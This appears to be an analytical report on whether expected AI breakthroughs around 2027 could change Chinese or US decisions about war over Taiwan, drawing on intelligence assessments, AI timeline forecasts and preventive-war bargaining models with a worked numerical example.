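# Taiwan, 2027 and Forecast AI Breakthroughs: Would an Expected AI Lead Change When China or the United States Acts?

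## Why are a Taiwan war and an AI breakthrough discussed together?

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island of about 23 million people, and has never ruled out taking it by force. According to US officials, the Chinese leader Xi Jinping has told the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, to be able to seize the island by 2027. In 2021, the American admiral Philip Davidson warned that China might move against Taiwan within six years, a period that commentators call the Davidson window and that also ends in 2027. Some artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters expect a breakthrough at about the same time, with AI systems becoming able to take over AI research from humans.

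A Taiwan war and an AI breakthrough are usually discussed together because of computer chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the United States restricts their sale to China. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argued that if Chinese leaders came to think the United States was about to gain an AI lead that China could never close, they might see an attack on Taiwan as a way to prevent it. But they also wrote that politics would still matter most in Beijing's decision, and that it is debatable whether Xi Jinping thinks an AI breakthrough is near.

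The argument holds only if Chinese leaders believe in the breakthrough, the PLA is able to fight, and Xi chooses war. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. The PLA could be ready for a war that Xi never orders, and Chinese leaders could take AI very seriously but respond by spending on data centers instead of going to war.

### The dispute over Taiwan

The dispute goes back to the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the Communists won the mainland and founded the People's Republic of China, while the defeated government of the Republic of China withdrew to Taiwan. The People's Republic has never ruled the island, which became a democracy in the 1980s and 1990s. Beijing says it would prefer to achieve what it calls "reunification" peacefully, but a 2005 law allows for force. For decades Beijing relied on threats and pressure, hoping the Taiwanese would eventually accept a settlement.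 Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that hope is fading because the Taiwanese public increasingly rejects unification. Over the same years, the military balance has shifted toward China.

The United States moved its diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979 and ended its defense treaty with Taiwan soon after. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of the same year, it supplies the island with defensive weapons and maintains the capacity to resist an attack on it. The Act does not oblige American forces to fight, and presidents have mostly declined to say whether they would, a policy called strategic ambiguity. Beijing therefore has to plan for American intervention, and Taipei cannot count on American support if it declares formal independence. China's decision about whether to attack also rests partly on a guess about American strength and will, and beliefs about AI could affect that guess.

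"War over Taiwan" can refer to actions of very different scale. In a quarantine, China would control some of the traffic in and out of the island and present this as law enforcement. Its coast guard might stop cargo ships for customs checks and turn back any that refused. A blockade, which is an act of war, would use warships, aircraft and missiles to close Taiwan's ports and airspace. An invasion would require landing troops across a strait about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, then keeping them supplied under fire. China might be able to impose a quarantine years before it could carry out a successful landing. Actions short of an invasion could still disrupt AI development, since a blockade could stop Taiwan's chip exports without any troops going ashore.

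### Windows and preventive war

Much of the argument about timing is about windows. A state faces a closing window when it believes it can achieve some aim by force now but will be less able to later. It has an opening window when it believes its chances will improve, which is a reason to wait. Either belief can be wrong. One forecast can produce both beliefs. If everyone expected the United States to pull far ahead in AI, Beijing might see a window closing while Washington saw one opening.

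A preventive war is one that a state starts to avoid fighting or bargaining from a weaker position years later. A pre-emptive war is one that it starts because it thinks it is about to be attacked. In June 1967, Israel struck Egypt's air force while Egyptian troops were massing on its border, which most accounts treat as pre-emption. Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive, because the reactor could not have threatened Israel for years. A Chinese attack on Taiwan to head off a future American AI lead would also be preventive.

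In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) trace the idea that shifts in power cause wars back to Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. They add that AI ability is much harder to measure than planes and missiles, which can be counted, so two governments could look at the same progress and reach opposite views about who is gaining.

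### What counts as a breakthrough

People in this debate use "AI breakthrough" for several different events. This report uses "AI milestone" as the general term for a forecast level of AI ability that people expect to change the balance of power.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues require it to match the most competent humans, while other writers require it to match only a typical person, and this choice can change a forecast of AGI's arrival by years. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Compute is the processing power, mostly from advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems.

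An intelligence explosion is rapid progress that feeds itself because AI systems do the research that improves AI. In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) breaks this loop into three stages: a more capable system supplies more research labor, the extra labor increases the total research effort, and the extra effort produces a still more capable system. The loop speeds up only if each stage passes on enough of the gain. The second stage is the doubtful one, because researchers also need compute to run experiments, and even a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Davidson therefore separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Recent evidence made him much more confident in the first claim but only moderately more confident in the second.

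The runaway version is more alarming for war and peace because it could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals and their nuclear deterrents. Some analysts imagine AI that finds hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or designs a shield that stops every missile. Others, including the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, think countermeasures would work even against a superintelligence. Fairly slow automation of research, with China a few months behind, would not threaten nuclear deterrents in this way.

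### Where the forecasts stand in December 2026

The most widely quoted measurements of AI progress come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled humans on a set of mostly software tasks and then checks which of them an AI can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human, not how long the model runs. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and on METR's original plot, horizons doubled every four months. An update added tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original set, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)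 reported in November that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

That pace multiplies the horizon by eight in a year. If it held, a model that could do a task of one working day would be followed a year later by one that could do a task of eight working days. The pace is faster than the long-run trend. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

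There are good reasons not to read a date for AGI directly off this curve. The estimates are noisy at the top, where there are few tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave one model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Tenfold increases in the horizon also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early progress less impressive, but it matters less for recent progress, which is well beyond the easier range. The tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported.

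In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The intern still needs a good deal of supervision. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also said it was making strong progress toward its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that this system would be able to set its own research questions.

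The earliest prominent dates for an AI breakthrough come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its main milestone is now the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect this milestone in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their methods gave dates more than a year apart for the superhuman researcher. The group's main model, fitted to the latest evidence, gave a median of February 2027, while a simple extrapolation of how much AI speeds up staff gave mid-2028.

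The largest influence on that forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of what METR saw also had more than one plausible interpretation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took the new forecasts seriously but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He wrote that he would be surprised if developers continued at full speed and had nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

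These dates have moved both later and earlier since 2024. In summer 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had a median forecast of 2027 for the intelligence explosion, and by April 2025 it had moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Around the end of 2025, his median was late 2029 for a lesser milestone, the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved it up to mid-2028. In August 2026 he gave even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029, and three months later he expected one in 2027. OpenAI's 2028 target, by contrast, has not changed since its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it in October 2025, as reported by Harvey (2025) in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*.

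A military takes years to build landing ships and train their crews, but a general staff that had tried to time a war by these AI forecasts would have had to replace its plan more than once in two years.

### Three ways the timelines could interact

The rest of this report tests three possibilities. One is that expected AI progress changes the decision to fight. Beijing might attack sooner because it fears an American lead, or wait because it thinks its own position will improve. Washington might become more or less willing to risk a confrontation. For either government's decision to change, its leaders, and not just engineers in San Francisco, must expect this progress and act on that belief.

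China could also go to war for reasons unrelated to AI, and the war would then change AI progress, chiefly by cutting the supply of compute. In *AI 2027*, China considers an attack only in response to the American lead in compute. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* objects that many AI forecasts overlook a war from other causes, such as nationalism, Xi's age and the fear of slower growth. The objection was strongest when forecasters had moved their predictions toward the 2030s, which left many years for a war to come first. If the November 2026 forecasts are right, there is much less time for that. But those forecasts assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows, and a blockade in mid-2027 would remove that condition rather than refute the forecasts.

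AI could become a factor in a war that began for other reasons. The same post raises the possibility that leaders in either country would grasp what advanced AI could do only after the fighting had started, and that fabs and data centers would then become targets.

Finally, the dates may merely coincide. The year 2027 is the centenary of the PLA's founding, and nobody chose it with AI in mind. The AI dates come from extrapolating test scores and research speed. Other events fall in the same period. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point to a Chinese Communist Party congress in late 2027, which could be Xi's last as leader, and to presidential elections in both Taiwan and the United States in 2028. If a crisis broke out in 2027 or 2028, its date alone would be almost no evidence of whether AI had played any part.

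## What did the 2027 date mean, and does it still hold?

The 2027 date reached the public on March 9, 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson, then the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee. Senator Dan Sullivan listed Chinese actions from the past year that alarmed him, including a border conflict with India, an embargo on Australia and the crushing of dissent in Hong Kong, and asked how they affected Davidson's timeline for a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. Davidson answered that China had long said it wanted to supplant American leadership by 2050, and that he feared it now aimed to do so sooner. Taiwan was one of its ambitions before then, he said, and he thought the threat was "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years."

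Davidson did not say "2027" in that answer. Others got the year by adding six to 2021. He cited the ships, aircraft and rockets that China was fielding and the way it had been acting, but no order from Xi or invasion plan. His warning was a commander's judgment of danger, and he did not present it as intelligence about a Chinese decision. Earlier in the same exchange, he had also told Sullivan that he needed the full $4.6 billion for the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, a program to strengthen American forces in the region, though that request doesn't make his warning insincere.

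Two years later, on February 2, 2023, CIA director William Burns told an audience at Georgetown University that the United States knew "as a matter of intelligence" that Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. Burns immediately added that the order did not mean Xi had "decided to conduct an invasion in 2027, or any other year" (Radio Free Asia, *CIA director*, 2023). In a television interview later that month, he said Xi and his commanders had "doubts today about whether they could accomplish that invasion" (DW, *China has doubts on ability to invade Taiwan, CIA chief says*, 2023).

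### Four claims behind one date

People who cite 2027 may mean a modernization goal, an order to be ready, a forecast of attack or a decision to attack. The Communist Party's leadership publicly set the modernization goal in October 2020, when it made the PLA's centenary on August 1, 2027, a milestone in a longer program to make the PLA a "world-class" military by mid-century. The goal covers the whole force, and China would have some such goal even if Taiwan were not an issue.

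The order that Burns described is specifically about Taiwan. It is not public, and Beijing has never confirmed it, so outsiders have to rely on US intelligence for the claim. American officials told Reuters that Xi has not withdrawn the goal, in a report The Straits Times published as *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan as unlikely before 2028* (2026).

Forecasts are easier to check. In a memo that leaked a week before Burns spoke, Air Force general Mike Minihan wrote, "My gut tells me we will fight in 2025." The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said he thought Minihan was right. The United States and China did not go to war in 2025. Burns had made no forecast, so Minihan's mistake does not count against him, although Radio Free Asia put both men in the same "increasingly long line of estimates" about when China might invade.

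Nobody has published evidence of a decision to attack. According to a critique in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, there was a conspicuous lack of evidence of any decision to use force, and the evidence that had persuaded many people that war was becoming likely had been "seriously overstated". That evidence was the intelligence about 2027, official Chinese statements that unification is imperative, and China's growing local advantage over US forces.

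Confusing these claims makes compatible statements seem contradictory. In December 2025 the Pentagon described a capability, writing that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027. In March 2026 the intelligence agencies described an intention, writing that China had no current plan to invade in 2027. Both statements can be true, but The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) presented the second as an apparent retreat from the first, which it summarized as a projection that Beijing "wanted to take" the island by force as early as 2027. The March assessment is also consistent with what Burns said in 2023. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, was more careful than The Star, writing that the assessment contradicts "a widespread interpretation" of Burns's remarks.

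### The case for danger around 2027

The military build-up is real and still accelerating in some areas. The Pentagon's December 2025 report called it "historic", according to *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025). A year later, a Washington defense consultancy calculated that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States does, according to *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (CBS News, 2026). Admiral Sam Paparo, who holds Davidson's old command, said on December 5 that in 18 months China had added more than 30 naval combatants, 200 modern fighters and over 800 ballistic missiles. He said its satellites had increased from 274 in 2021 to more than 1,200. China would need satellites to find and track American ships coming to Taiwan's aid.

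Xi's age and political position are a second source of worry. He is 73, and a Party Congress in late 2027 will decide whether he gets a fourth term, which would run to 2032. If he wants to be the leader who recovered Taiwan, he cannot wait as long as his predecessors did.

*Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard*, an article in a US Air Force journal, makes the fullest argument that delay hurts Beijing. Gregory Moore, a professor of government, imagines Xi watching 13 dials, each showing whether delay helps or hurts him. Two point toward waiting, because the PLA is improving and a struggling economy is a reason for caution. The other 11 point toward acting sooner. They include Taiwanese identity (by 2022 only 3.6% of people on the island called themselves Chinese), China's shrinking population, American arms and aid for Taiwan, and China's current lead in hypersonic anti-ship missiles, which are so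 fast and maneuverable that the United States has no reliable defense against them. Moore concluded that an invasion was likely within one to three years and more likely than not before the 2027 congress.

The count of 11 to 2 overstates the case for hurrying, because ten of the 11 come in pairs that measure nearly the same thing. The pairs cover chips, American support for Taiwan, hypersonic weapons, hostility between Washington and Beijing, and Taiwan's drift away from the mainland. Merging them leaves six reasons to hurry. The dials also carry equal weight, so the PLA's readiness counts only as much as one of the two hypersonic dials, although an unready army could lose the war and a small change in missile defenses probably would not decide it. Some of the reasons are slow to take effect, and Moore himself allows that population decline may matter little in the next few years.

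At least one pair has also changed since Moore wrote. He expected American support for Taiwan to keep deepening, and in December 2025 the Trump administration did announce a record $11 billion arms sale to the island. But since a trip to Beijing in May 2026, Trump has held back a further package of about $14 billion and called it a "negotiating chip". If Chinese leaders think American support is weakening, that pair now favors waiting.

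Moore's best point, which does not depend on the count, is that Xi may believe the PLA is ready even if Western analysts are right that it is not. Xi has repeatedly removed senior officers, and those who remain have strong reason to tell him good news. He would act on what he believes, so an accurate outside estimate of PLA readiness is only a partial guide to what he will do.

### The case against

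John Culver, who spent 35 years in US intelligence and was a leading CIA analyst of East Asia, reads 2027 as the date by which Xi wants the PLA materially prepared for major combat operations if he orders them. He does not read it as a deadline for invasion. Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Culver warned of "surprising and troubling advances" by the PLA since 2021 and told readers to expect more new equipment. But he also said that the PLA had never held a realistic exercise involving all the forces that a major landing or blockade would need, and that its drills around Taiwan were mostly meant to show displeasure.

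Culver expects Xi to secure his fourth term anyway. If he is right, the congress is a weaker motive than Moore suggests. A quick victory would silence Xi's critics, as Moore argues, but a leader who is already likely to win has little reason to risk so much on a war just before the congress. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2025) describe the PLA as the "centerpiece of Beijing's quest for status and prestige" and say that a failed invasion could set China back by a generation.

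A landing on Taiwan would carry a high risk of failure because landings are hard, and the island's crowded western coast, backed by mountains, would make this one harder. One US official told Reuters that it would be the most difficult operation any military had tried since the Allied landing in Normandy, and that "way too many pieces" were not yet in place. The PLA also has almost no recent experience of war, and last fought a major one in 1979, against Vietnam. Chinese military writers call the complacency that comes from long peace "peace disease". *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines whether the PLA is ready for battle.

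Xi's anti-corruption campaign has removed so many senior officers that the Central Military Commission, the seven-member body through which the Party commands the PLA, now has only two active members, including Xi. Officials told Reuters that the PLA had probably accomplished less in 2025 than it intended because of the campaign. An invasion needs the navy, air force, missile force and army to work to one plan, and losing most of the top command very likely makes that harder. The purges make the PLA less able to fight, but they may also make a mistaken order more likely, given Moore's worry about who is left to give Xi bad news.

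In *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, Liu (2026) points to construction in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, as evidence that war is not imminent. When he was growing up there, people expected a war. Today the province is full of new railways, industrial parks and technology clusters, and a new international airport is being built three kilometers from Kinmen, an island that Taiwan controls. Liu argues that governments preparing for imminent war harden and mobilize, and do not invest this heavily in places that missiles would hit. This is a fair point about the mood in Fujian, and he concedes that it doesn't rule out a conflict. But it is weak evidence about 2027 in particular. An army can use runways and railways too, and if only a handful of men in Beijing were planning a war, provincial builders would carry on as before.

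### What US officials said in 2026

The intelligence agencies published their judgment on March 18 in their Annual Threat Assessment, a public report to Congress. Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reported the main finding, that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in ..." and have no fixed timeline for unification. The agencies thought Beijing would prefer to get the island without force, that PLA progress was "steady but uneven", and that Chinese officials knew an amphibious invasion would carry a high risk of failure.

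This was the first of the year's statements to directly address a Chinese plan, but the word "currently" limits it, since plans can change faster than armies can. The Star noted that the public version did not explain its reasoning and that it appeared while Trump was taking a softer line on China. The Washington Times (2026) accused the agencies of minimizing the threat. Trump's softer line may have influenced the wording, but Burns had publicly said much the same about Xi's intentions three years earlier, under a president who repeatedly promised to defend Taiwan.

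On October 1 Reuters reported that US officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. It cited two current officials, one former official and another person familiar with the matter, all unnamed. Their two main reasons were that the purges had set back the PLA's preparations and that Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's presidential election in January 2028, which some Chinese officials hoped would bring in a friendlier government.

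The first explanation depends on what the PLA can do and would no longer apply if the PLA caught up, while the second depends on what Xi would choose and would apply even if every landing ship were ready tomorrow. The vote, whose date is known, could close Beijing's current window of opportunity.

The US Army still plans around 2027. At a conference in Honolulu on October 27, General Ronald Clark, the commander of US Army Pacific, was asked whether the Davidson window was still relevant. "The answer for us at USARPAC is yes," he replied, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026). Clark was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021 and helped prepare his testimony. He explained that 2027 is the date by which his forces should be ready, not a forecast of when fighting will start. His command has been rotating troops, equipment and supplies through the island chains of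 the western Pacific, and he intends to continue after 2027.

Clark's use of the date illustrates how little a readiness target reveals about intentions. Both armies now have a readiness target for 2027, and no one infers from the American one that Washington has decided to fight that year.

Admiral Paparo spoke last and was the most worried. *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman, 2026) reports what he said at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California on December 5. Paparo said he had always avoided treating 2027 as a "go by date". He thought China had long been ready for a war of necessity, one it felt forced into, and was now working toward readiness for a war of choice. He said any announcement that the PLA was ready would be "more or less a political declaration". He thought it more useful to ask how confident Chinese leaders were and how fast that was changing.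 "The hour does grow nigh, and their confidence is increasing," he said.

This is hard to reconcile with a Reuters report from nine weeks earlier, in which an official suggested that Chinese officers were dissatisfied with their readiness. Both may be right, because confidence can rise from a low starting point, and Burns had described real doubts in 2023. The two accounts disagree more plainly about training. The official told Reuters that China's 2025 exercises had been smaller and less threatening than in the past several years and had "bounced back a bit" in 2026. Paparo called the 2026 training the largest and most joint ever, and said that the previous record was set in 2025. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Paparo added that the 2026 training took place later in the year than usual. They may also have been counting different things, with one referring to the drills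 staged around Taiwan and the other to all of the PLA's training.

Paparo has a professional reason to stress the threat, since his command competes for weapons with the war in Iran. But he did not claim that an attack was coming, and he disputed that the Iran war had made China harder to deter, saying that the anti-ship weapons most useful in a fight over Taiwan had mostly stayed in storage. He thought the United States could do little to stop the PLA's build-up and should aim for forces strong enough to deter China from using what it builds.

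### Does AI appear in these assessments?

AI is prominent in the March threat assessment, but not in the part about Taiwan. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major subtheme of the whole document, and the agencies called China the most capable competitor to the United States. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. In her full statement, included in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she discussed AI under technology and mentioned its use in choosing targets in recent wars. Several pages later, under China, she discussed the PLA's growing ability to seize Taiwan, but did not connect it to AI.

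The agencies did not list AI among the factors Beijing would weigh in a decision to use force. They named the PLA's readiness, politics in Taiwan and the chance of American intervention, and mentioned chips only as something the world would lose in a war. The officials who spoke to Reuters in October did not mention AI, and neither did Davidson or Burns in the statements that made 2027 famous. Clark came closest, but his remark was about how much to spend on cheap autonomous equipment, not about an AI milestone. Even Moore, who was looking for every reason Xi might have to hurry, had no dial for AI, though he had two for chips.

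All of this is evidence about what American officials think drives Beijing, or what they will say about it in public. The classified assessment may contain more, and an expected AI breakthrough could affect Xi's decision through a factor already on the list, such as his estimate of whether American forces would win. But the agencies had two obvious places to say that a coming American AI lead might provoke an attack, and they left it out of both. The only date they attached to China's AI ambitions was 2030, three years after the supposed danger date.

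### After January 2028

American and Taiwanese officials now talk less about a single year and more about a series of political events. Each event gives Beijing or Washington a reason to wait for the outcome or react to it.

| Date | Event | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | PLA centenary | Date of the modernization goal and of Xi's reported order |
| Late 2027 | 21st Party Congress | Likely start of Xi's fourth term |
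| January 2028 | Taiwan's presidential election | Beijing learns whether a friendlier government is possible |
| May 2028 | Taiwan's new president takes office | In 2024 the PLA held large drills within days of the inauguration |
| November 2028 | US presidential election | Could show how willing Americans are to fight abroad |
| January 2029 | Trump leaves office | End of the period in which, according to Trump, Xi promised not to invade |

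Officials fear Taiwan's vote most. Its ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which champions an identity separate from China's, has won the last three presidential elections. The sources told Reuters that Beijing may look increasingly to force if the DPP wins a fourth in a row, especially if President Lai Ching-te is re-elected. "If that happens, I think 2028 becomes pretty sporty," one official said. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, also expects the danger to come later. Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense Previews Reagan Forum as Taiwan Warns on China* (2026) quotes his warning that China could "launch something major" after the 2028 elections. He said the threat existed but might be delayed.

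Local elections in November gave an early but unclear sign of how the vote might go. *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that the DPP made large gains but failed to unseat mayors in key cities from the Kuomintang, the party that favors closer ties with Beijing. Chinese officials who hope for a change of government can still take some encouragement from these results, though less than before.

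There is less agreement about whether Beijing would also wait for the result of the American election. Three of the people who spoke to Reuters thought it might, because American voters have grown tired of military action abroad. One official disagreed, saying that Beijing sees both parties as largely aligned on Taiwan. Beijing has never confirmed the promise that Trump says Xi gave him.

Nearly all of the reassurance in these assessments is about invasion. Montgomery and Yoshihara think that Western planners give invasion too much weight and that China might prefer a method with smaller losses. Lawfare has made the same case, noting that Beijing has been building up its irregular and paramilitary forces at sea, its surface fleet and its nuclear arsenal as well as its landing forces. Paparo spoke of constant Chinese testing in the "gray zone", meaning pressure short of war. A coast guard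 quarantine would need little of what the PLA lacks. Purges at the top of the army would hardly affect it, and Beijing could call it off without admitting defeat.

US officials believe that China learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that it must move fast and avoid getting bogged down, which is a reason to doubt that Beijing would choose a quarantine or blockade. Either would work slowly, giving Washington weeks to assemble a fleet and Taiwan time to ration its fuel. A leader who had accepted that lesson might instead wait until the PLA could land troops on Taiwan. But if Xi wanted only to punish a DPP victory, or to show Taipei how easily he could close its ports, he would not need to wait for the PLA to be ready to invade, in 2027 or later.

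## When would fear of a rival's future AI lead make a state attack now?

War destroys lives, money and often part of whatever the two sides are fighting over, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer. Theorists who treat war as failed bargaining therefore ask why governments sometimes fail to reach one. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two answers that apply to AI.

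Governments hide what they know about their own strength, so rivals can disagree about who would win a war. In early 1904 Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to fight. AI could lead to the same kind of mistake, because a government may be unable to prove how good a secret system is without helping its rival to counter it.

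The other answer is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both governments agree about who is strong and what each wants. No court or police force makes states keep their bargains. Suppose one state is about to become much stronger. It would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and its rival would rather accept that promise than fight. But both know that the stronger state will be able to break its word and will have good reason to. The rival may therefore attack while its chances are still good.

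Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) found that the danger of war comes from shifts in power that are both large and rapid. A state that expects to lose power slowly can bargain for compensation along the way. If the loss will come all at once, the rising state may be unable to offer enough now to make up for what it will be able to take later.

Better information does not always make war less likely. Britain spent much of the 1930s unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions hoping to satisfy him. As his aims became clearer, Britain became more willing to fight, which Powell thinks is hard to explain if wars come only from uncertainty. A Chinese government that doubts whether American AI will change the balance of power might likewise become more willing to attack if it became convinced that AI will do so.

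In these models a rising state has no reason to attack, because it will be able to get more later. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war anyway. So if Beijing expected to grow stronger, it would have a reason to wait, but it might still attack.

### A worked example

A simplified version of these models can show how strongly a state would have to believe in a coming AI shift before it attacked. Two states dispute something worth 1 in each period, such as a year, to whoever holds it. The state that expects to decline chooses between fighting now and waiting.

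| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | How much the next period counts compared with this one | 0.9 |
| p | The declining state's chance of winning a war now | 0.5 |
| c | What the war would cost it | 2 |
| D | How far its chance of winning falls if the AI shift comes | 0.2 |
| q | Its belief that the shift will come next period | Unknown |
| e | The share of the shift that a war would prevent | 1 or 0.5 |

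Holding the stake forever is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10 in the example, so the losses from a war equal a fifth of the total value in dispute.

If the state fights now, it wins the stake for ever with chance p and pays c. Unless the war prevents the entire shift, the remaining part still weakens its position afterwards. Fighting is therefore worth

p/(1 − d) − c − (1 − e)qdD/(1 − d).

If it waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole stake for the current period, worth 1. From the next period on, the rival will offer only just enough to prevent a war. The future is then worth as much as a war begun next period, when the chance of winning may be lower. Waiting is worth at most

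1 + d[(p − qD)/(1 − d) − c].

The state attacks if fighting is worth more than waiting, which simplifies to

eqdD/(1 − d) > 1 − p + c(1 − d).

The left side is the future loss that a war would prevent. In the example, losing 0.2 in every period from the next one on is equivalent to losing 1.8 today. The state multiplies this by the probability it assigns to the shift and by the share of the loss that war would prevent. The right side is the gain from waiting. The state gains 0.5 by having the whole stake for one period instead of an even chance of it, and another 0.2 by delaying the cost of war.

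If a war would prevent the whole shift, the state attacks once it thinks the shift is more than about 39% likely (0.7 / 1.8). If a war would prevent only half the shift, that threshold rises to about 78%. If a war would prevent less than about 39% of the shift, the state doesn't attack even when it is certain the shift is coming.

The next table changes one thing at a time and leaves the rest as in the example, with a fully effective war.

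| Change | Belief in the shift needed for an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Chance of winning now is 0.3 | 50% |
| Chance of winning later falls by only 0.1 | 78% |
| War costs 10 | 83% |
| The fall of 0.2 is spread evenly over three periods | No belief is enough |
| The rival can offer at most 0.6 of the stake | 17% |

Nobody has measured these quantities for Taiwan, so the percentages are not estimates of the danger. But the example shows that speed matters a lot, since a loss that would justify war if it came in one year does not justify it if it takes three. The state also never attacks if the damage from war would exceed 13, which is more than the whole stake is worth. A nuclear exchange would surely do China more damage than Taiwan is worth to it.

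### Where Taiwan fits the model badly

A Chinese leader could have two different motives for a preventive war. He might want Taiwan itself and fear that American AI will put it out of reach. A successful invasion would then solve most of the problem, as long as China could later hold the island against a stronger America. Or he might fear the American lead itself, as in the argument by Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, and attack Taiwan to cut off the chips it depends on. In that case, taking the island would achieve little unless the loss of its factories greatly slowed American AI.

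The model assumes that the rival could concede the whole stake today, which does not fit Taiwan. Washington does not own the island and could not hand it over, even for a year. It could offer only much smaller concessions, such as fewer arms sales or a statement opposing Taiwanese independence. The model's assumption sets a high threshold for attack, because the state attacks only if even a complete concession would not be enough. The threshold is lower when the rival can offer less, as in the last row of the table.

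Taken literally, though, a smaller offer can make a state attack even if AI plays no part. With a chance of winning of 0.5 and a cost of 2, a state would attack if waiting would get it less than 0.3 of the stake. China controls none of Taiwan today and has not attacked. Its leaders must think that they are less likely to win than this example assumes, expect a war to cost more, or value something about the present arrangement, such as the fact that Taiwan has not declared independence. Any of these would mean that they would need a stronger belief in an AI shift before they would fight.

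The fall in China's chances should also account for the PLA's growing strength. If the PLA's own progress will add 0.1 to its chances while American AI subtracts 0.2, the net fall is only 0.1, and China would have to think an American AI lead twice as likely before attacking now made sense. The model also assumes the fall is permanent, whereas China might expect to regain parity within a few years by copying or stealing the technology.

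Timing is another difficulty. The November forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are about work inside AI companies. China's chance of winning a war would fall only after that research had led to better weapons, defenses or cyberattacks and American forces had learned to use them. A Chinese leader who accepted the forecast for 2027 could still think the military effect was several years away and would arrive gradually.

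In the model, war also settles the dispute for good, but a war over Taiwan might not. A defeated China would still have nuclear weapons and would probably still claim the island, while a defeated United States would still have its AI companies. The fighting could also wreck the chip factories, leaving neither side with them.

### The conditions for a preventive attack over AGI

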